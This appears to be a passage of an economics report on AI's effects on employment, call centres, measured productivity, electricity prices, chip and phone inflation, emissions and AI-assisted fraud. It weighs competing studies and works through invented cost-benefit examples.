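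ADP's clients are also not typical of American employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and leaves out firms that started after January 2021, so when a young programmer joins a new start-up instead of a bank, it looks like a lost job.

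### What had already gone wrong before ChatGPT

Even a real decline may have causes other than AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupation were to be claiming benefits each month from 2015 to October 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, this risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. If AI had been the main cause, the risk should have kept rising as more companies adopted it.

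The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and the change in exposed occupations closely tracks those rates. When Frank and colleagues controlled for interest rates, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost no more of the change. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law had just made software developers more expensive to employ.

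Frank and colleagues also examined over 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT existed, graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already taking a smaller share of highly exposed jobs than earlier classes had. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a weak market for graduates in general. But the extra pay that graduates earned in more exposed first jobs shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release, which fits the AI explanation better.

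Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations started early, but argue that the early fall accounts for only part of it. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise by about November 2022. The other 17 came later, and the decline continued after interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

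The two papers also study partly different people. People usually have to lose a job to claim unemployment benefits, so a graduate whom nobody hires may never appear in the claims data. If AI affects employment mainly by reducing hiring, those data would hardly show it. The LinkedIn profiles include new graduates, but their job histories end in December 2024, before most companies had AI agents that could work for hours on their own.

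Frank and colleagues argue convincingly that the decline began for other reasons and that ChatGPT's release is a poor dividing line between the periods before and after AI. They do not explain why young people in exposed jobs were still falling further behind in June 2026. AI is a plausible cause of some of that later decline, but attributing the whole 19% to it would be a mistake.

### Comparing people who use AI with people who don't

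Exposure ratings show what AI could do in a job, not whether workers use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured actual use through surveys, and Denmark's statistics office linked the answers to official employment records. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They compared how earnings and hours had changed for users and non-users of AI chatbots since before the chatbots arrived.

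The average effect on both was close to zero, and the estimates rule out anything larger than 2% by December 2024. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large time savings. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Any benefit from that extra work did not reach the workers' pay, so it either went to employers or customers or was too small to matter.

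Chatbot users were slightly more likely than non-users to change occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few users moved to affect the average. Ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job, so chatbots may not have caused the moves or the faster earnings growth.

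Denmark has had a similar decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that companies that encouraged chatbot use were not driving it, since they hired and dismissed young workers at about the same rates as other companies. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that companies buy chatbots and then stop hiring beginners. But an American study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum found that, from 2023, junior employment fell at companies that advertised jobs for generative AI specialists, compared with companies that did not. The companies that advertised these jobs are unusual, though, and may have had other reasons to change whom they hired.

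Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect that reaches both. If companies with AI cut their prices and take customers from companies without it, the jobs disappear at the companies without it. If clients pay every translator less because AI has become an alternative, translators who avoid AI lose as much as those who use it. Researchers can use employment records to tell precisely which groups have pulled ahead of others, but not how any group would have fared without AI.

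### Call centres

Customer support is a likely place for job losses, because experiments have found that AI speeds up the work and companies can sometimes automate whole conversations. Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight show employment lower than a year earlier. Many people in poorer countries got their first formal office job at a call centre, so the decline also means fewer people can move into better work this way.

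Despite the decline, the outsourcing industry in the Philippines is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Both findings can be true because the Philippine figure also covers software and back-office work, and a global total can fall while one country's rises.

AI may be helping to move some of these jobs abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. If an American company uses AI to move a support job to Manila, the move appears as a loss in American data and a gain in Philippine data. A count of net public benefit has to include both, and the job may be worth more to the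 person in Manila.

Given the timing, AI is a plausible cause, but the Revelio figures alone cannot separate its effect from that of self-service websites or a hiring pause after companies took on many support staff during the pandemic. AI may also have eliminated more jobs than the 5.3% fall suggests if call centres would otherwise have kept growing.

### Entering a lost job in the ledger

Suppose an employer replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year with an AI service that does the same work and costs $40,000 a year to run. The saved wages are only a transfer from the worker to the employer. The public gains because she is free to produce something else. If she immediately started an equally well-paid job, the world would have her new output in exchange for $40,000 worth of computing. If she earns less than before or finds no work, the gain is smaller.

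Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated how much laid-off workers lose in earnings in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011). They followed American men who had spent at least three years with a larger employer and then lost their jobs in a mass layoff. Over the next 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. Both figures are discounted and include time out of work as well as lower pay afterwards.

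The table applies these estimates to the invented example, using a discount rate of 5% and assuming the job would otherwise have lasted 20 years.

| Value over 20 years, $ thousand | Low unemployment | High unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Wages the employer no longer pays | +623 | +623 |
| Cost of the AI service | −498 | −498 |
| **Employer's gain** | **+125** | **+125** |
| Worker's lost earnings | −70 | −140 |
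| **Total** | **+55** | **−15** |

When unemployment is low, the worker earns $553,000 of the $623,000 in other jobs. This $553,000 is the value of the labour AI has freed. The other $70,000 is her entire loss and part of the employer's saving, so it is a transfer from her to the employer.

The employer would switch at any cost below $50,000 a year. The public gains only if the AI costs less than about $44,400 when unemployment is low, or $38,800 when it is high. At $10,000 a year, the public would be more than $350,000 better off in either case. The risk is therefore greatest with what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which are just cheap enough to replace people but not much better than them. Weighting by income can also change the result. If the worker has half the income of the people who gain, and η is 1, her $70,000 loss counts as $140,000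 and the low-unemployment total also falls to −$15,000.

The table still leaves out the distress of losing a job. If her life satisfaction drops by half a point for a year, the British Treasury's valuation puts that loss at about $8,500, though some of the drop comes from the lost income that the table already counts. The harm to her health could be far larger. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter estimated that men who lost long-held jobs in Pennsylvania at age 40 could expect to live 1 to 1.5 years less. Even if a year of life is valued at $100,000, which is low by American regulators' standards, that loss would outweigh the $55,000 gain.

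These estimates are based on established male employees, many of them in manufacturing, who had more to lose than a 24-year-old who has worked in a call centre for a year. But most of them could look for similar work at another company. Someone whose whole occupation is shrinking may not have that option, so her loss could be larger.

If the ADP data are a good guide, most of the people AI has harmed so far are people who were not hired. The closest comparison is with students who graduate in a recession. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession at first earned about 9% less than they otherwise would have. The gap halved within five years and disappeared within ten. On a salary of $45,000, the total loss is roughly $20,000 per graduate before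 discounting. An established worker loses much more in a layoff, but the $20,000 is an average for the whole graduating class, including people who found work straight away.

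## National productivity statistics and why they lag

If AI is making companies more productive, the gains should eventually appear in national statistics, which cover nearly every company rather than a sample of executives or workers. American labour productivity has grown faster since 2023 than it did in the 2010s, but economists disagree about how much of the faster growth comes from AI. The statistics are a poor guide to a technology's effects in its early years because they leave out many of its benefits and count much of the spending on it as output.

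### What the statistics count

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the official figures for labour productivity. Its August edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) explains how the BLS measures output and hours. The BLS measures output by subtracting what farms, governments, nonprofit institutions and households produce from GDP, which leaves about 76% of GDP. It estimates hours mainly from a monthly survey of employers, then subtracts paid leave and adds unpaid overtime and the hours of self-employed people.

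Many American hospitals and universities are nonprofits, so the headline productivity figure excludes them. If AI lets a nonprofit hospital screen twice as many X-rays with the same staff, that figure doesn't change.

Free services also add little to measured output. Suppose a woman stops paying an accountant $200 a year because a free chatbot answers her questions just as well, and she spends the $200 on restaurant meals. Measured output stays the same, although she now has both the advice and the meals. Her gain is part of the consumer surplus that valuation surveys are meant to estimate.

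Productivity statistics capture better quality only if statisticians can measure it. They calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index, so any error in the prices becomes an error in output. If a $20 chatbot subscription becomes twice as useful at the same price, they should record that the price of a given amount of help has halved and that output has doubled. They have adjusted computer prices this way for decades, using measures such as speed and memory, but there is no agreed measure of the quality of legal advice. The unmeasured gains could be large, because a survey of American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's gains seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs.

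Poor measurement of quality can also make AI look better than it is. If a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot that gives worse answers, and charges customers the same price, the statistics show the same output from fewer hours.

Spending on data centres raises measured output before anyone benefits from them. American companies import many of the chips, and statisticians subtract imports, so GDP rises by less than the companies spend. Developing a model generally counts as investment too, at roughly what it cost to make, whether or not anyone finds it useful. Once open, a data centre needs very few workers. One that earns $1 billion a year with 200 employees brings in about $2,500 for every hour they work, so it raises the national average even if its customers get little from the computing they rent. The effect on total factor productivity is smaller, because that measure excludes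 the contribution of capital.

Other spending on AI adds almost nothing to measured output. When employees spend a month learning to use an AI system and reorganising their work around it, the statistics include their hours but not the skills and procedures they have created. The best-known explanation for why the gains from a new technology appear late is based on these intangible investments.

### The productivity J-curve

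Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018, final version 2021) that unmeasured intangible investment distorts measured productivity growth. They say the statistics understate true growth while companies are building intangibles, then overstate it later, when those intangibles help produce things that statisticians count.

The derivation starts from the usual formula for growth in total factor productivity:

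gA = growth of output − capital's share × growth of capital − labour's share × growth of hours

Suppose people also produce new intangibles that the statistics leave out. True output is then measured output plus the new intangibles. The stock of intangibles from earlier years is also an input, just like machines and labour. Correcting the formula means subtracting the contribution of that stock, which the usual calculation credits to productivity, and adding the growth in new intangibles:

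true growth = (1 − h) × (gA − sU × gU) + h × gI

Here h (written η in the paper) is the share of true output that consists of new intangibles, and it determines how much weight each part gets. Subtracting true growth from measured growth gives the error:

measured growth − true growth = h × (gA − gI) + (1 − h) × sU × gU

The table defines the symbols and gives invented values for an early year and a late year.

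| Symbol | Meaning | Early year | Late year |
|---|---|---|---|
| gA | Measured growth in total factor productivity | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| h | New intangibles as a share of true output | 3% | 4% |
| gI | Growth in investment in new intangibles | 50% | 0% |
| sU | Income earned by existing intangibles, as a share of measured output | 2% | 7% |
| gU | Growth in the stock of intangibles | 30% | 6% |
| | **Measured minus true growth, in percentage points** | **−0.9** | **+0.5** |
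| | **True growth** | **1.4%** | **1.5%** |

In the early year the error is 0.03 × (0.5 − 50) + 0.97 × 0.02 × 30, or about −0.9 points. Investment in intangibles is growing very fast, and the statistics leave out nearly all of it. In the late year the error is 0.04 × (2.0 − 0) + 0.96 × 0.07 × 6, or about +0.5 points. Investment has stopped growing, but companies now have a large stock of intangibles, and the usual formula counts what that stock produces as productivity. Measured growth quadruples between the two years, although true growth hardly changes. Plotted over time, the error falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly tracing a J.

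### How large the hidden investment has been

Nobody can observe the intangibles directly, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred their value from share prices. If investors value a company at $3 billion and it owns $1 billion of measured assets, they attribute the other $2 billion to intangibles. In nearly 270,000 yearly observations of American companies, a dollar of ordinary assets added about a dollar to a company's market value, while a dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) added between $1.50 and $2.80.

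They had no similar data on computers and software. Earlier research had estimated that each dollar of these assets came with roughly $12 of market value, with a wide margin of error, so they assumed a more cautious $10. On that assumption, every dollar a company spends on software comes with $9 of training, new procedures and other intangibles.

After adjusting for intangibles related to R&D, hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Software accounted for most of the difference, raising the level by about 12.4%, while hardware raised it by about 3.2%. R&D slightly lowered it, because companies had been investing in research at a steady pace for decades and the two errors nearly cancelled. If the true multiplier for hardware and software is well below $10, the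 15.9% estimate is much too high.

The adjustment also doesn't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Official growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, and adjusted growth fell slightly more, from 2.20% to 0.71%. Companies were building hidden intangibles in both periods, so counting them raises growth both before and after the slowdown.

In *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (2026), Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues applied a similar method to data from 2006 to 2020 on listed companies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. After adjusting for software alone, they found that official figures understated American growth by up to 1.4 percentage points. Adding R&D and organisational capital (a company's accumulated procedures and management practices) raised the gap to up to 1.6 points. The errors were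 much smaller in Europe and Japan, where the researchers suggest companies relied on American software and were reluctant to spend heavily on reorganising themselves.

If hidden investment pays off later, the United States should then have had the strongest recovery in measured productivity, and Bounfour and colleagues note that it has. This is modest support for the theory, because the United States differed from the other four countries in many other ways. The software data are also rough, because Bounfour and colleagues did not have figures for each company's software assets and estimated them mostly from industry averages.

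Both studies assume that investors price companies correctly. If AI shares are in a bubble, this method counts the excess value as hidden capital and overstates productivity. Using the resulting estimate to defend the AI boom would be partly circular, because the estimate depends on the same high share prices it would be used to justify.

Neither study measured the hidden investment that has come with generative AI, but the equation gives a rough idea of how much it would take to hide a given amount of growth. American GDP is about $32 trillion. To hide one percentage point of growth in 2026, unmeasured investment would have to be about $320 billion higher than in 2025, even before any allowance for intangibles that companies already have. That is about $2,000 per American worker, or roughly one extra week of each worker's time. Most firms still use AI so little that a full point is hard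 to believe. A tenth or two of a point would take only an extra half-day to a day per worker, which is plausible.

### Telling a slow success from a failure

The main objection to the J-curve is that it predicts disappointing figures in the early years of a successful technology, but a failing technology would produce them too. A believer in AI can therefore explain away any amount of bad data by saying that companies are still investing.

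In the example above, true growth in the early year is 1.4% only because the calculation values the new intangibles at what companies spent on them. If the training and reorganisation turn out to be useless, the official figure of 0.5% was closer to the truth.

A later rise in measured productivity wouldn't immediately show whether the technology had succeeded. If the companies in the example gave up on it and their employees went back to ordinary work, the 3% of true output that had been going into intangibles would go into things that statisticians count. Measured output would then rise by about 3%. For a year or two this would look like success, but a real success would keep measured growth high for much longer.

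The theory also doesn't specify how long the lag should last, so someone could use it to defend a useless technology for decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American companies were still building up software-related intangibles at the end of 2016, two decades after that J-curve began. Electricity took about 40 years to raise growth substantially.

Supporters could make the theory testable by naming a date in advance. The early 2030s would be reasonable for AI, because most of the chips that companies are buying now will have worn out by then, and Wachter and Wachter's break-even calculation also runs to 2030. If AI investment had levelled off by then and productivity was growing no faster than it did in the 2010s, hidden investment would no longer be a convincing explanation. The test requires investment to have levelled off because, under the theory, measured growth can stay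 low for as long as spending on intangibles keeps accelerating.

Researchers could get an earlier answer by following individual companies. If those that put the most time into AI training and reorganisation produce no more per hour a few years later than similar companies that put in little, that time was probably wasted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a related test, under which a technology that generates no significant intangibles does not qualify as a general-purpose technology at that time. But the test relies on share prices, so a technology could pass during a bubble and fail after a crash.

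### The American figures for 2025 and 2026

American labour productivity grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and puts growth from then until autumn 2025 at 2.7% a year.

Average productivity growth depends heavily on the starting date. Productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022, so some of the later growth was recovery. Growth averaged 2.4% a year from 2022 to 2025, but only 1.4% from 2021 to 2025. The BLS reduces this problem by comparing whole business cycles. In the current cycle, from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 but the same as the average since 1947.

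The figures also change after publication, and the table shows revisions for five successive quarters. Its sources are the August release, the March edition of the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), which reports the 8 December revision.

| Productivity growth from the previous quarter, annual rate | Earlier figure | Later figure |
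|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| January–March 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The average change is 0.8 percentage points. These are annual rates, so even the largest revision altered the level of productivity by only about 0.3%. Growth over a full year is steadier. For the year to the third quarter of 2026, the BLS first reported 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and later revised it to 2.4%. But a 0.3% revision is still about three times the yearly gain that executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues attributed to AI.

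Some revisions come from new data on output and others from new data on hours. The latest revision followed an increase in estimated GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. In March, the BLS left output unchanged but lowered its estimate of hours for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025, after more complete data showed that employers had fewer workers than it had thought. This raised estimated productivity because the same output was divided by fewer hours.

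Very little of the recent growth has reached workers. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.2%, while hourly pay fell by 0.1% after inflation. Labour's share of output dropped to 52.9%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall in real pay is not good evidence against AI, because consumer prices rose by almost 4% over that year, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. But it does mean that higher productivity doesn't prove most people are better off.

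### Whether AI explains the rise

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the gains from AI had become visible. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He based this on strong economic growth and job gains that were far smaller than statisticians first thought. He saw the faster productivity growth as a sign that companies were moving from building intangibles to benefiting from them.

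Official figures have since weakened his case. He relied partly on an estimate of 3.7% annualized GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025. The BLS first reported 2.6% growth in business output for that quarter, then cut it to 1.3%. It put productivity growth for the year at 2.2% in March and 2.1% in August, well below his estimate of 2.7% and below the 3.0% of 2024. His estimate is closer to productivity growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, which the BLS first put at 2.8%. But that figure has probably fallen too, since the BLS now reports much lower growth for the last quarter of 2025.

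Alex Imas also changed his mind in early 2026. He first wrote in his review of the evidence that the gains found in experiments were not yet appearing in national data, but in March he concluded that the revised figures showed signs of them. A lower estimate of hours shows that productivity grew faster than statisticians had thought, but it does not explain why.

In their Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues instead attribute most of the pickup to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Other economists have pointed to a wave of new businesses after the pandemic, workers' moves to jobs that suited them better, and labour shortages that pushed companies to automate. Carollo and colleagues do note that AI tools already seem to be speeding up research, which could raise productivity further.

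They completed most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the 4.9% growth in summer 2026. That figure is a weak reason to reject their conclusion, because productivity had grown even faster in summer 2025, at 5.2%, before slowing to 1.6% and then 0.8% in the next two quarters. Reuters suggests that the latest surge could explain why employers hired so few people while the economy grew strongly. But strong output and weak hiring also always produce high measured productivity, whatever causes them, and investment in data centres was one source of that output.

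The timing and size of the increase both support the Federal Reserve economists' view. Productivity growth was already 3.0% in 2024, when companies used AI much less than they do now. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues attributed a gain of about 0.1% a year to AI, while American productivity growth is about 0.6 points a year higher than in the previous business cycle. If the executives are right, AI accounts for about a sixth of the increase. Their estimates were rough and covered four countries, so the true share could be considerably larger, but it would have to be several times larger for AI to be the main cause.

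The J-curve is also hard to reconcile with the claim that companies are already benefiting from their investments in generative AI. The five largest spenders are roughly doubling their capital expenditure in 2026. If intangible investment grows along with measured investment, as the method assumes, companies are still in the early phase, when official figures should understate growth. Older investments could be raising productivity now instead, since Bounfour and colleagues found that American companies built up large hidden assets alongside software before 2020. If so, the J-curve could explain part of the American recovery, but generative AI would not have caused that part.

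James Pethokoukis (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, finds the Federal Reserve paper's conclusion unsurprising in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*. He expects AI to raise productivity later and thinks businesses will then be eager to announce it. They probably will, but such announcements would be no more reliable than today's earnings calls. Brynjolfsson has sometimes made a more modest claim. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quotes him as saying that "we're creating the potential to have massive productivity gains". Few economists would dispute that, but it describes an expected benefit.

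### Evidence by industry

If AI is driving the increase, productivity should be growing fastest in the industries that use it most. The information sector, which includes software, publishing, film and telecommunications, fits this prediction. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole.

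This sector also sells AI, which makes the result harder to interpret. Carollo and colleagues find that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. These companies have very high sales per employee, so their growth raises the sector's productivity even if their customers gain little. Technology companies also cut jobs after the pandemic, which reduced hours worked independently of AI.

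The sector is also too small to explain the whole national increase. It produces roughly 6% of American GDP, so if its productivity grew 5 percentage points a year faster than usual, national productivity growth would rise by about 0.3 points. That would be about half the difference in growth between the current business cycle and the previous one, and only part of it would come from using AI.

Manufacturing productivity has grown much less. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a first estimate of 0.3% annualized growth for manufacturing in that quarter. Over the year to the second quarter, manufacturing productivity rose by 0.9%. Factories have less use for language models than offices do, so the gap is consistent with a gain from AI. But manufacturing productivity had hardly grown since 2007, so a similar gap might have appeared without AI.

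The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expect the largest gains in finance and highly skilled services. They already report positive effects, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. One possible explanation is the J-curve, since managers can see new skills and procedures that don't yet show up in sales. Another is that the executives are overestimating the gains, like the programmers in the METR trial, who believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. If the executives are right, measured productivity at their companies should catch up once they spend less time reorganising, but it won't if they are overestimating the gains.

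## Effects on people outside the transaction: estimates of external costs and benefits

National statistics leave out most of AI's effects on people who neither buy nor sell it. Researchers have to estimate these effects one at a time, and they lack good figures for several of the most important ones.

### When a higher price is a cost

Data centres can raise the price of phones and make people who live nearby ill. Both effects harm people outside the transaction, but only the illness is clearly an external cost.

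Suppose a memory chip sells for $10 and is worth $14 to someone buying a phone. Demand from data centres pushes the price up to $15, so she doesn't buy the phone, and an AI company that values the chip at $20 buys it instead. She loses the $4 she would have gained. The chip maker earns $5 more, and the AI company gains $5. The total gain across all three rises by $6, the difference between the chip's value to the AI company and its value to her.

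If a chip used for AI would otherwise have gone into a phone, the lost phone is a real cost, but the AI company has already paid for it in the price of the chip. Producer surplus subtracts that payment, so listing the phone under external costs would count it twice. Pollution does belong under external costs, because nobody compensates the neighbours for it.

This reasoning doesn't hold when a price is below the cost of supply. Electricity tariffs often spread the cost of new power lines over all customers, so households can end up paying for part of the lines a data centre needs. A central bank may also raise interest rates in response to higher prices, which can put people out of work.

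### Electricity bills

Until recently, data centres may have made American electricity cheaper. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimated in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centre growth between 2019 and 2024 left average residential rates about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

This can happen because much of the cost of a power system is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and wires and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), each of which needs $40 of fuel. It has to charge $140 per MWh to cover its costs. If data centres buy another 2 million MWh and the equipment to serve them adds only $100 million a year, the price falls to about $132. If the equipment adds $400 million a year, the price rises to about $157.

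Data centres might have gone to states where electricity was getting cheaper anyway. To deal with this, Watten and colleagues used the length of the interstate highways the government planned in each state in 1947. The plan helps predict where companies built data centres, and the researchers argue that it has no other connection with electricity prices once population and GDP are taken into account. That is debatable, because highways also affected how spread out American towns are, and spread-out towns need more wire. The researchers worked at or with EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electricity companies. They warn that supply constraints could reverse the result.

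Supply constraints have since become severe in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year. The price of one megawatt of this capacity rose from $28.92 a day for 2024/25 to $325 a day for 2028/29, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent monitor, attributes $29.4 billion of capacity charges over the last four auctions to data centres, or 46% of the total. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for centres still to be built.

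In the first half of 2026, capacity for data centres accounted for $11.11 of the $114.50 wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour. If suppliers passed all of this on, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $111 more. Total wholesale costs rose by $38 per MWh in a year, mostly because energy itself became more expensive. The $11.11 excludes any effect that data centres had on energy prices or transmission, according to Utility Dive (2026), so their full effect was probably larger.

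Much of the extra capacity money is a transfer. Every plant that wins a place in the auction gets the same price, including plants that opened decades ago, so their owners earn more for doing the same thing. High prices would normally also lead companies to build more plants, but New Jersey's investigation found that construction obstacles, uncertain future demand and possible changes to market rules have discouraged investors. PJM (2026) reported that its latest auction secured less capacity than its standard requires. Customers therefore face a greater risk of shortages, which is a real cost. PJM also notes that the auction's $16.4 billion value overstates the bill, because some customers buy power under separate contracts.

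Texas could see larger increases. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled 371 announced data-centre projects and found that, in one representative case, they would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. About a third of the increase comes from transmission charges and the rest from wholesale prices. It falls to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants near the data centres, and rises to 1.87 cents if data centres don't share the cost of transmission. Companies often announce projects that they never build, so the true effect may be much smaller.

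### Chips, phones and inflation

The research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). The average is rising partly because cheap models are disappearing. IDC expects companies to sell about 180 million phones for under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Many of the people who miss out will be poor, and some of them have no other way to get online.

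AI has also raised American inflation. Carollo and colleagues judge that higher prices for data-centre inputs and software have been "large enough to boost headline inflation". The Minneapolis Fed's *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* reports that prices for consumer video and computer equipment fell by 6.5% a year before the pandemic but rose by 12.2% in the year to July 2026, and attributes the increase mainly to AI. This category makes up 2.4% of core consumer spending (which excludes food and energy), so the change added about 0.4 percentage points to core inflation. On roughly $19 trillion of core spending, that is about $76 billion a year.

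Some of this may not be inflation. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) attributes more than 0.15 points of headline inflation to computer software and accessories alone. But *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) identifies two problems with the price index for these products. The index includes flash drives, whose prices rose by about 70% in a few months, but it is applied to a spending category that contains none. It also makes no explicit adjustment for quality, so a spreadsheet program that costs more because it now includes an AI assistant is treated as the same product at a higher price. In one of the paper's scenarios, correcting both problems removes well over half of the rise in the index.

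Most of the genuine increase is a transfer to chip makers. Many of them are in South Korea, so the increase would count as a loss for the United States but as almost no loss for the world as a whole. The effect may also be temporary. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook expects productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within a few years (Irwin 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). Effects on other borrowers look small so far. Goldman Sachs estimates, according to Axios, that AI companies' borrowing has raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and may have reduced those companies' investment by $10 billion.

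### Emissions, air and water

Greenhouse gases are a clear external cost, because most of the people they harm have no part in the sale. A rough estimate for AI in the United States is

climate damage = electricity used × emissions per unit × damage per tonne

Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, and EPRI projects 9% to 17% by 2030. Steady growth towards the middle of that range would put them at about 6.4% in 2026, or 270 million MWh. Nobody publishes AI's exact share, so this estimate assumes it is half. An average American megawatt-hour produces about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne at $190, counting harm to people worldwide.

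135 million MWh × 0.37 × $190 = $9.5 billion a year

At the $51 a tonne that the American government used in 2021, the damage is only about $2.5 billion. If coal plants supplied all the electricity, the damage would be about $26 billion at the higher price. Emissions from chip factories and from data centres abroad would add to these figures. Even so, climate damage of this size is small next to the $172 billion a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated AI is worth to its American users.

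Local air pollution could do comparable harm. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) estimates that pollution from American data centres and the plants that power them could cost the public more than $20 billion a year in illness and early deaths by around 2030. This is an upper projection and covers all data centres, not just those used for AI. Power plant emissions can spread over several states, while pollution from a data centre's own diesel generators and gas turbines mostly affects people nearby.

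Data centres' water use is easier to measure than the harm it does. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, mostly for cooling. This direct use is small nationally, at less than half of what American public water systems supply in a day, but a large data centre in a dry county can still use water that farms or households need. Generating the data centres' electricity used another 211 billion gallons, often far from the data centres themselves.

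### Fraud, break-ins and patches

AI makes some crimes cheaper. In a 2024 experiment, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent different kinds of phishing email to 101 people. Of those who got emails that AI had researched and written automatically, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. AI could write such emails to thousands of people for very little money. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

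The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024. Victims often don't know whether a criminal used AI, and many of these crimes would have happened without it, so any estimate of AI's share is a guess. If it were 5%, the loss due to AI would be about $0.8 billion. Stolen money is technically a transfer, but most analysts don't count a thief's gain as a benefit. Victims' distress and the money banks spend on prevention are costs whether or not that gain is counted.

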